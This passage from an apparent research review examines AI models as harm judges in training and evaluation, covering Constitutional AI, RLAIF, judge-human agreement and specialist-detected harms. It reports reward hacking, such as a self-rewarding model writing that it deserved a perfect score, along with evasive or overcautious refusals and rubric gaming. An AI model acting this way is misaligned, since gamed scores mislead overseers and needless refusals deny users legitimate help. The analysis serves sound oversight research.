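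The comparison has other problems. The AI-label policies had an extra stage of harmlessness training, because they began reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while the human-label policy began from a pretrained model. The old labels and the new ratings also came from different groups of workers. But Anthropic used the same training prompts and settings for all its reinforcement learning runs, so differences in these can't explain the result.

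A fairer test of the AI labels is to compare the policies before and after training on them. Training started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, and the same raters judged that model and the resulting policies under the same instructions. Reinforcement learning made the model significantly more harmless. I take this as good evidence that the judge's labels changed the policy in a way that people approved of. The comparison can't show that human labels collected under the new instruction would have done worse, because Anthropic did not collect any.

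AI labels are also easier to update. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasiveness, it could rewrite a few principles and run the judge again, while the human labels stayed as they were. This advantage comes from the lower cost of relabelling and has little to do with how well the judge recognises harm.

### Google's comparison

Lee and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing only the labels. They used Anthropic's published harmlessness data, which has more than 40,000 pairs of replies for training. Each pair already had a human label, and a large PaLM 2 model supplied a second. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. All the reward models and policies started from the same extra-small PaLM 2 model.

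Human evaluators then marked each reply as harmless or harmful, with three of them assessing every item. The researchers chose this over a ranking because many replies were equally safe, which made them hard to rank. (If the same was true of Anthropic's models, the tie-breaking instruction would have decided many of its comparisons.)

| Harm labels used in training | Replies rated harmless | Adjusted for length | Reward model's agreement with held-out human labels |
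|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 64% | 64% | – |
| Human | 76% | 78% | 72.1% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 88% | 91% | 69.7% |

The policy trained on AI labels gave harmful replies 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the one trained on human labels, a statistically significant difference. The adjustment for length matters because reinforcement learning tends to change how much a policy writes, and length can sway raters. Here the adjustment made the gap slightly larger.

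The evasiveness problem can't easily explain this result. Evaluators only had to decide whether a reply was harmful, and an evasive reply usually isn't. If training on the old Anthropic labels produced evasiveness again, that should have helped the human-label policy.

A policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure. The main results give no helpfulness score for the policies trained on harmlessness, so PaLM 2's labels may have made the policy more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues did test helpfulness, but as a separate task with its own labels and policies. On that task, evaluators preferred the AI-label policy to the starting policy 63% of the time and preferred the human-label policy to the starting policy 64% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Summarisation was also a tie, so harmlessness was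 the only one of the three tasks on which AI labels beat human labels.

The last column of the table shows that the reward model trained on AI labels agreed less often with held-out human labels than the one trained on human labels, yet it produced the policy that people rated as less harmful. Part of the explanation is that the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on that source had an advantage in predicting them, including their quirks. Lee and colleagues found something similar in summarisation. They trained two policies on labels from differently prompted judges, and the policy with the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) won more often after training. They conclude that this kind of accuracy may not reflect how useful a reward model is, and that the better test is to train a policy and have people evaluate it.

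Two details of the method limit what the result shows. To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers had a language model compare responses from four promising candidates with the starting policy's, then read a dozen examples themselves. A model's judgement therefore influenced both sides of the comparison, even though people judged the final result. The researchers also penalised movement away from the starting policy about fifty times as heavily as Anthropic did. Overoptimisation grows with that movement, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the same labels would work in training that moved the policy further.

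We can't learn much about subtle harm from either test. Anthropic's workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they found only the harms they thought to provoke and could recognise in the text. Google's evaluators read individual replies. Lee and colleagues say that in fields such as medicine and law, preferences from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

Both judges are also old. Anthropic's was a pretrained model from 2022, the other was PaLM 2 from 2023, and neither paper includes a newer one. A current judge would probably recognise more kinds of harm, but a current policy would also produce harms that are harder to spot, so I would not assume that the 12-point advantage has grown.

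### How much comes from a stronger judge

PaLM 2 Large was far more capable than the extra-small model it was training, so some of the improvement may have come simply from passing the larger model's abilities to the smaller one. Developers can also do this by training the small model to imitate the large model's answers.

Sharma and colleagues (2024) examined whether the gains from AI feedback depend on the judge being a stronger model than the one that wrote the training answers, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many projects at the time fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then applied reinforcement learning with GPT-4 as the judge. The second step appeared to help a lot. But when the researchers had GPT-4 write the original answers too, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, and fine-tuning alone on GPT-4's answers beat the existing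 two-step methods. The gains also varied considerably with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation. The experiments tested how well models follow instructions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to harm.

Google's harmlessness test lacks a comparison with an extra-small model fine-tuned on PaLM 2 Large's own replies to the same provocative messages. If that model had also reached a harmless rate of 88%, there would be little reason to credit the reward for the improvement.

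A developer training a small model may not care whether the judge is more capable than the model, since the result is a less harmful model either way. But a company training its most capable model has no stronger judge, so it needs to know whether a judge can improve a model that is as capable as the judge.

*Constitutional AI* comes closer to that situation, because the judge and the policy came from the same series of models. Training on the judge's labels made the policy more harmless even after it had learned from the revisions. A stronger judge can't easily explain this gain. The reward model was also trained on human helpfulness labels, but these are unlikely to explain the gain either, because training purely for helpfulness made Anthropic's policies more harmful.

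Lee and colleagues tested weaker judges on other tasks. On summarisation, they replaced the large judge with an extra-small one, and people still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). After adjusting for length, the 68% fell to 59%. The reward model trained on the extra-small judge's labels agreed with people only 66.4% of the time, so a mediocre judge was enough to produce a useful gain. That fits the theory if many of the judge's errors were random.

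When the researchers removed the reward model and had the small judge score summaries directly, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length, and to the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. In the one experiment where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, on helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A model can evidently improve its own answers this way, but this may not hold for harms it doesn't recognise, because unhelpfulness is usually visible in the answer.

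Lee and colleagues mixed human and AI labels for summarisation and saw no improvement over human labels alone. They thought that other ways of combining the two might still work.

### Replications on small models

Anthropic's method relies on a model that can criticise and rewrite its own answers, and a small model may do neither well enough. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a Meta model with roughly a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest. Llama 3 wrote its own critiques and revisions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, then compared pairs of Llama 3's answers under Anthropic's principles. Zhang trained Llama 3 on about 5,000 of these comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

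On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness fell by 9.8% on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations. The score dropped from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first turn and from 5.28 to 4.28 in the second, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the loss.

The trained model also showed signs of collapse. It sometimes ended an answer by repeating the same polite closing, offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the revisions, which the model itself had written before GPT-4o labelled anything. Many of them contained strings of repeated emojis, and the model learned to imitate the repetition. Zhang suggests that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, and recommends having a stronger model clean up the revisions first.

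Zhang reports no human ratings. The paper compares the final model with one that went through neither stage, so the fall in attack success could be due more to the revisions than to GPT-4o's labels. The experiment tests self-judgement only in the critiques, because the judge in the second stage was GPT-4o, another company's model.

One example in the paper shows that AI labels don't automatically prevent evasive answers. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. In one answer, the assistant claims that the question would take an immense amount of research, and in the other it explains that bank robbery is a serious crime and that past successes are no reason to celebrate it. GPT-4o compared the answers under a principle about toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and chose the first. Anthropic's final raters would probably have chosen the second. GPT-4o may have applied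 the principle reasonably, since neither answer is toxic, but a policy trained on many such labels would learn to make excuses. A single example can't show how common such labels were.

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only critique and revision and did not train on the results. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and a Llama model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its internal activations, so that any later improvement would have to come from the critique. They then gave each model 90 harmful prompts and had it answer, criticise its answer and rewrite it.

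The two Llama-based models improved the most, and the reasoning model eliminated harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice that their answers were harmful, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 failed, it tended to recognise the problem but add a warning instead of removing the harmful content. A judge looking for warnings might approve of that revision.

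The results for Qwen2.5 are relevant to how developers question a judge, because the model's knowledge of harm showed up under only one of two kinds of question. After the modification, it almost always answered "no" when asked whether a described action was wrong, and its score on that test fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. It could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. Anthropic's two-option format may therefore have drawn better judgements from its model than the open-ended critiques did.

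I would be careful about applying this result to ordinary models. Removing refusals also damaged Qwen2.5's arithmetic and general knowledge, and that damage may partly explain its poor critiques. Anthropic's original reviser was trained only to be helpful and had not been modified in a similar way.

### Models that set their own reward

In all the training experiments so far, the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. A *self-rewarding* model can instead keep scoring its own answers as it trains, so each update affects both the answers and the scores. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* showed that such a model can keep reinforcing its own confident mistakes on reasoning problems.

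Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, on scores it gave its own answers without any criteria. Most of the 2,400 training prompts were about the model itself, including its feelings and welfare, and some were moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one from 0 to 9. Training reinforced the answers that scored above their group's average. In half the runs, the scoring prompt also included a statement that the model was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself.

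The untrained model already tended to rate its own answers highly. When Zhong asked it to grade 248 of them, it gave a single number for only 71, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. Training rewarded the rating step only for producing a valid number, so the model got no direct reward for rating itself generously. But answers that drew higher ratings still became more common. In one run, the model learned the obvious shortcut of writing in the answer itself that it deserved "a full Band 10/10".

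Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, starting each run with the same model and using the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings much as a person would, while others declared their love for the universe, talked like Party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave other identities, from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many trained versions also claimed to be conscious, although Zhong found that some of these would say yes to almost any question.

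The formula for self-reward in the previous section can't explain this variation, because it depends only on the starting policy and would give all 60 runs the same result. Zhong did not test the cause, but I think it may be that real training uses a limited sample of answers. A small chance difference early on, such as one answer getting a 9 and a similar one an 8, could change both the model's next answers and how it scored them. A developer who ran the training only once could not have known how much of the result was due to chance.

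Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The model is tiny, nobody rated the answers for harm, and a company training an assistant would tell the judge what to look for. In Google's same-checkpoint experiment, by contrast, the judge stayed frozen, its prompt described what a score of 10 meant, and people preferred the trained policy. Zhong's judge had neither fixed weights nor a standard to apply, so comparing the two experiments can't show which of these accounts for Google's result.

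## How often model judges agree with people about harm

Researchers usually check a judge without training a policy on it, because training one and then paying people to rate it is slow and expensive. Instead, they collect a sample of responses, have both people and the judge mark each one as harmful or harmless, and calculate how often the labels match. This figure is the judge's accuracy if they treat the human labels as correct, or an agreement rate if they treat people as raters who can also be wrong.

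### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose that people and a judge label the same 1,000 responses, with these invented results:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| People say harmless | 10 | 890 | 900 |

The judge and people agree on 900 of the 1,000 responses, or 90%. But the judge misses 90 of the 100 harmful responses, and a program that called every response harmless would also score 90%.

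Kappa corrects for this by discounting the matches that chance would produce. With p_o as the observed agreement, and p_e as the agreement expected from two unrelated raters who use each label as often as these two do,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this example, people call 10% of responses harmful and the judge calls 2% harmful. If their ratings were unrelated, they would both say "harmful" 0.2% of the time and both say "harmless" 88.2% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 88.4%. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or about 0.14. By a common convention, kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

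A low kappa doesn't show whether a judge misses harm or raises false alarms. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model judged counselling replies and matched mental-health specialists on 77.9% to 86.8% of them, with kappa between 0.33 and 0.39. Those figures resemble the invented case, but this judge caught more than 91% of the replies that the specialists called harmful, so a good part of the disagreement must have come from false alarms. Used as a reward, such a judge would make a policy too cautious, while the judge in the table would leave nearly all harmful replies unpenalised. A useful study therefore reports both kinds of error.

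### Anthropic's 438 questions

Before training on AI labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could pick the better of two replies to a conversation. Anthropic researchers had already written 221 such questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models were getting well over 90% of them right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtler tests of harmlessness. In some of these, the correct choice was a harmless and helpful reply over an evasive one.

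The researchers compared two kinds of judge on the full set of 438 questions. One was a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The other was a language model that answered each question as multiple choice, with no training on labels of harm. Larger language models did better, and step-by-step reasoning helped them considerably. Averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The researchers expected from this trend that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference model.

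This result made it reasonable to try AI labels in 2022, but it is weaker evidence about harm than it may look. The comparison was with a model trained on crowdworkers' labels, not with crowdworkers answering the same questions. The answer key was Anthropic's own, and the overall score mixes harm with helpfulness and honesty.

A second test dealt only with harm. The model judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 conversations, half of them harmful. The researchers kept a conversation only if the crowdworker who took part in it and an independent reviewer had each given it the lowest or highest possible score. This removed the cases people are unsure about, where a judge is also most likely to be wrong.

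### Judges from 2025 and 2026

On general safety data, recent model judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other, at least when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in assistants, used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide whether a response broke a particular rule. Six people labelled 30 responses each, and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). Pairs of people who labelled the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The first figure is based on only 180 comparisons and the second on 90, so the two-point gap is well within the margin of error. A judge from another company did equally well.

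*Chain of Risk* (2026) used two smaller models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3, as judges. They agreed with three human annotators on whether a final response was unsafe at a kappa of 0.74, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.68. The models could score higher without having better judgement than a person, because if each annotator makes some random mistakes, a more consistent judge will match each of them better than they match one another. The sample had only 80 items, balanced across types of failure, so it can't show how these judges perform when harm is rare.

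Agreement between model judges and people varies with the kind of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with human annotators on prompts in South Asian languages. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges unreliable on financial advice and better on overt harm such as violence. Agreement also varies between judges. In a test with users showing signs of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) reported a kappa against a human consensus of 0.75 for Gemini and 0.56 for Kimi.

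Some of the weak results are due more to the question than to the judge. *PsychoSafe* (2026) had people and models rate refusals on four criteria. Two were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response refused at all, and the two human annotators agreed on these with kappas of 0.85 and 0.89. The other two used a scale from 1 to 5, and the annotators' kappas fell to 0.20 for psychological grounding and 0.29 for relevance. The model judges also agreed with people more on the yes-or-no questions than on the scales. Part of the drop occurs because ordinary kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. But a judge also can't reliably match both annotators when they disagree with each other.

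These studies appeared between March and June 2026, so they don't cover models released since. A newer judge would probably do better on blatant harm, though there was little room left to improve. It isn't obvious what doing better would mean on criteria that people disagree about.

### Whose judgement is the standard

When people disagree about harm, a judge's score depends on which people the researchers asked. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they removed 19 careless raters, each conversation still had 104 ratings, whereas most projects collect between three and five. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were unsure.

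An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority view on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's was. A judge that matched one of them perfectly would therefore score only 66% against the other. It would look dangerously lenient if it matched the crowd and was scored against the expert, and overcautious in the reverse case. The experts wrote the guidelines for raters, so their labels probably follow company policy more closely than the crowd's do.

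Small panels make the standard even less reliable. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so the "correct" label depends heavily on which raters were chosen. A panel of 104 would nearly always settle on "safe", which is more stable but discards the objections of 40% of the raters.

Groups of raters differ, so a model judge may resemble some groups more than others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extended the work on diverse raters to generated images. It also prompted models to answer as a member of one of 30 demographic groups, such as Asian women of Generation X, when rating an image. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether such prompts work. They gave 23 open-weight models texts that people had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy, with a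 total of 43,402 human ratings.

The researchers compared how each group's ratings were spread over the five-point scale, rather than the average ratings, because groups with the same average can still rate differently. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the same Reddit comment for offensiveness, and the two averages were identical. But the men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. The researchers' similarity score depends on how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. A perfect match scores 1, and these men and women would score 0.75 against each other.

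The models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators when the models were given no demographic instruction. For instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as judges, the average gap between how well they matched White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step along the scale. The models matched the ratings of men and women equally well.

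Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator made their ratings match Black annotators' ratings less closely, especially on offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The researchers conclude that the prompt brings out a stereotype of the group. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but were no better at following the demographic instruction.

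Offensiveness is only one part of harm, and the researchers left out the DICES safety ratings because those ratings used a different scale. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to comparing moral judgements. It asked people and models about reasonableness in the legal sense, and the models' answers were more like those of older, white, male and more educated respondents. The differences on single questions were small but added up over the full set. The two studies' findings on gender conflict, perhaps because their tasks differ.

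Leanings of this size barely affect an agreement rate, but training can amplify them if they are consistent. Human labels have leanings too, but a developer who dislikes them can recruit different people. Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest that telling the model judge to impersonate those people is a poor substitute.

### When the judges agree with one another

Developers short of human labels sometimes ask several models and treat agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with 42 judges, including fine-tuned and otherwise adapted versions of the same models. In their clearest comparison, five of the judges (GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people had rated every answer. The researchers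 calculated the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| What the raters scored | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people. On task quality, which has verifiable requirements, the figure was 88%. The judges shared a view of what made a good answer, but on the subjective criteria it differed from people's.

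Another part of the study more closely resembles how AI preference labels are collected. Model judges picked the better answer in 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions. Their kappa was 0.45 with one another and 0.13 with people. The 0.13 is hard to interpret because the dataset pooled its annotators, so it is impossible to tell how well they agreed with one another. Newer models also agreed little with people. When judges scored the health answers one at a time, the correlation between GPT-5.5's scores and people's was only 0.12.

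On linguistic acceptability, a single model judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's ratings. Averaging five judges raised this to about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a third person. The researchers extrapolate that adding more similar judges would raise it to at most about 0.40. Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges, which made up most of a single judge's shortfall, but not the errors they share. Fine-tuning judges on human labels made them use more of the rating scale but barely brought their rankings closer to people's.

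The nearest equivalent for harm, rather than answer quality, is *StereoTales* (2026), which had people and models rate how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. The models broadly followed the human ratings, but averaged 0.11 points lower and used the top rating about a third as often. They also disagreed with one another less than people did. The gap between model and human ratings varied with the demographic attribute in the stereotype. This pattern was similar for models from American, European and Chinese developers, so picking judges from different countries would not have removed it.

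Judges can also disagree substantially with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three models built to detect unsafe text. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed at a kappa of 0.66, but their agreement with ShieldGemma was only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime, and more about chemical weapons. Disagreement tells a developer which cases a person should review, because at least one judge must be wrong or applying a different standard, whereas an error that all the judges share would not be flagged this way.

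### How many human labels a judge can save

Even if model judges can't replace human raters, a developer who uses them might need fewer raters. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many fewer a developer would need to measure how good a model is.

The judge's verdicts alone are not enough, even when agreement is high. Let b be the share of a policy's responses that are truly safe, p the share of safe responses that the judge approves, and q the share of harmful responses that it rejects. Then

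agreement = b × p + (1 − b) × q

error in the estimated safe share = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

The two kinds of mistake add up in the first formula but offset each other in the second. In the invented table, the judge approves 98% of the responses and people approve 90%, so the judge's estimate is 8 points too high even though it agrees with people on 90% of responses. At that level of agreement, the estimate can be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

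The standard remedy is to have people label a random subset, measure the judge's average error there, and subtract it from the judge's average over a much larger sample. This removes the bias on average, but the correction is only as precise as the small human sample allows. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

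1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the table, ρ is 0.19 and the multiplier is 1.04. A thousand human labels plus unlimited verdicts from this judge would be worth about 1,040 human labels.

The main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the policy it evaluates succeeds. Then ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. To save more than half when measuring harm, the judge must make mistakes less often than the policy writes harmful responses. If the policy is harmful 2% of the time, the judge must be wrong less than 2% of the time, and this gets harder to achieve as the policy gets safer. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could save up to three quarters of the labels.

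Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot comparison, using judges such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. The saving was usually less than half, and often much less. It exceeded half mainly when a strong judge assessed a much weaker model. Those judges are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample and that nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance, so methods that drop either assumption might do better. Sorting responses into groups before sampling rarely got the researchers past a factor of two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds information about the judge's error rates into the estimate. That requires knowing something about those rates for the policy in question, and Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can vary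 widely from one model to another. The theorem also treats the human labels as the truth, which is hard to accept for harm given the DICES results. It limits only measurement, so a developer can train on any number of AI labels but will still need a substantial number of human labels to find out what the training did.

### After the policy has trained against the judge

An agreement rate measured before training can stop being informative because training changes the mix of responses. In the earlier example, 18% of the policy's responses were blatantly harmful and 2% subtly harmful, and the judge rejected only the blatant kind. Training could remove the blatantly harmful responses and leave the ratio of subtly harmful to safe responses unchanged.

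| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are harmful | 20% | 2.4% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 98% | 97.6% |
| Kappa | 0.94 | 0 |
| Harmful responses that the judge catches | 90% | 0% |

Before training, this judge has a higher kappa than any of the judges in the 2026 studies above. After training, it can't detect the harm that remains, although its agreement rate has hardly changed. The judge was still worth using, because the policy improved a great deal. This is a mild case, because the judge only fails to penalise subtle harm, whereas the one in the painkiller example rewarded it.

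The agreement studies weren't designed to sample from policies trained against the judge being tested, so they can't rule this out. A developer could check by having people label the trained policy's responses, including those the judge scores highest. In the example, people would have to read about 820 responses to find 20 harmful ones, and the judge couldn't narrow the search because it approves them all. The readers would also have to recognise a missing dose or bad legal advice.

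## Harms that specialists find and model judges miss

A model judge and an ordinary rater can agree that a reply is safe because both have missed the same harm. For example, few people without medical training would notice that a reply about painkillers leaves out the maximum dose. Researchers have therefore started to compare judges with specialists, mostly in mental health, less in child safety, and very little in medicine or on harms that depend on local culture. The judges in these studies miss harms, but one of them also flagged most of the replies that counselling experts found harmless.

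### Why a judge might miss a harm

Some replies do harm by what they leave out. In an example from *MHSafeEval*, which tests models as counsellors, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous. The counsellor remarks that the client doesn't seem too concerned about the risks and asks why. A good counsellor might ask that too, but this one never tells the client that an overdose can kill.

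Other harms build up over many turns. In the same paper, a client reports that a partner has been reading their messages and is now checking their location. The counsellor says that they have talked about this a few times, and asks whether the client's noticing such things so often is part of a pattern. That might be a fair question to ask once, but repeating it over a whole session teaches the client to distrust what they have seen. A judge that reads only one exchange can't tell the two cases apart.

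Recognising a harm can also take professional knowledge. Clinicians helped to write the criteria used in the psychosis study mentioned earlier, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*. If a user believes that the neighbours are sending messages through the television, the criteria count it as unsafe to explain that this is impossible, because the user may go looking for more evidence. Many people would think that explanation kind. The criteria also count it as unsafe to agree with the user or to call the belief a delusion.

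Whether advice is harmful can also depend on local law and custom. Secretly recording a conversation with a landlord is lawful in some American states and a crime in others, so a model judge can't determine whether advice to do it is harmful without the user's location.

Some harms happen after the conversation and aren't visible in it. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for a cheerful social-media quiz about people's first pet, childhood street and mother's maiden name, which are also common security questions. The user reveals that the players shouldn't realise what they are giving away. Without that detail, the request could have come from a teacher or a thief, and no specialist could tell which from the text.

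### Judges that apply a clinical rubric

Model judges that apply a detailed clinical rubric agree most closely with specialists. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested this agreement on 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with different levels of suicide risk. The specialists were two clinical psychologists and four licensed counsellors or therapists, with 8 to 21 years of experience, and three of them rated each conversation. The judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the same 30-item form as the specialists. One criterion is whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when it needed to.

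The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. A consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge was better than a clinician, but these figures give little reason to think it was much worse. In the most common disagreement, the judge rated the potential for harm as high where the clinicians saw best practice.

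All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company whose employees wrote the paper. They had trained on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The 0.77 therefore measures how consistently trained people apply this rubric, and independent clinicians might not agree with its standard of safety.

*VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test itself, reports that narrower questions and a flow structure helped bring agreement between experts and judges to at least 0.77. The psychosis study took a similar approach, using seven yes-or-no questions developed with advice from three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists. Two human raters applied the questions to 64 replies and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, while Gemini agreed with their consensus at 0.75. A majority vote of three model judges did no better than Gemini alone. One question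 asks whether the reply fails to suggest professional help, which explicitly directs the judge to look for an omission. By contrast, the researchers cite an earlier study by Park and colleagues that used broad criteria and a ten-point scale and found very little agreement between judges and people.

Narrow questions probably raise agreement partly because they leave out what is hard to judge. The psychosis researchers first tried their criteria on three sample cases and refined the criteria on which raters disagreed. A judge can reliably check whether a reply suggests professional help, but judging whether the suggestion suited this user at this moment is harder. A model trained on the first check could pass it by ending every reply with the same stock sentence.

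### Reading the whole conversation

Bentley and colleagues' judge read entire conversations of up to 20 turns, so a judge can apparently follow this kind of harm across at least that many turns. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), the judge also saw all the earlier messages but scored each reply separately. A clinical psychologist scripted the user's side of 14 ten-turn conversations, and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini) each answered every script five times, producing 2,100 replies.

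In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.8 out of 10 for recognising the crisis over the whole conversation, but only 3.6 on the second and third turns, when the teenager was first disclosing it. A reward based on the overall average would barely reflect those low early scores. Bentley and colleagues' rubric avoids this problem by basing the rating for each aspect of safety on the worst behaviour in the conversation.

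Combining aspects of safety into one score can also hide changes in each. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 to 9.2, while the score for giving safe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. The weighted total barely changed. A policy trained on that total could get worse at one of these skills as long as it got better at the other.

A model judge produced all of these scores and no specialist checked them, so the study can't show whether the judge missed anything a clinician would have noticed. The scoring platform belongs to the first author's company. The researchers also didn't run the same judge without the earlier messages, which would have shown how much those messages help.

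There is better evidence that many of these harms don't appear in short exchanges. When *MHSafeEval* removed multi-turn interaction from its attacks, the share that drew a harmful reply fell from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1. A model judge decided what counted as harmful here too, but drops that large suggest that a developer who labels only single exchanges will rarely collect labels on this kind of harm.

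### Child safety and the bare refusal

*CAREBench* covers early signs of harm to children, such as an adult asking for help winning the trust of young gamers or a child growing dependent on a chatbot. Thirty parents labelled most of the replies, and a licensed clinical psychologist labelled those in the mental-health categories. A practitioner from a children's advocacy centre reviewed prompts about grooming. Three model judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, each scored replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (severe). The researchers tried several ways of turning those scores into a verdict.

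| How the verdict was reached | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Majority of judges score 3 or more, no worked examples | 0.36 |
| Weighted average of at least 1.1, no worked examples | 0.50 |
| Majority of yes-or-no verdicts, with worked examples | 0.46 |
| Equally weighted average, with worked examples | 0.50 |
| Weighted average of at least 1.7, with worked examples | 0.55 |
| A second parent, for comparison | 0.52 |

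The final panel agreed with the human labels (kappa 0.55) about as well as a second parent did. The researchers chose the panel's weights and cut-off to maximise this agreement, so 0.55 is probably slightly too high, and the figure for agreement between parents comes from only 30 prompts. The paper gives no separate kappa for the psychologist's 130 verdicts, so the result is mainly about parents and can't show how well the panel would match a specialist.

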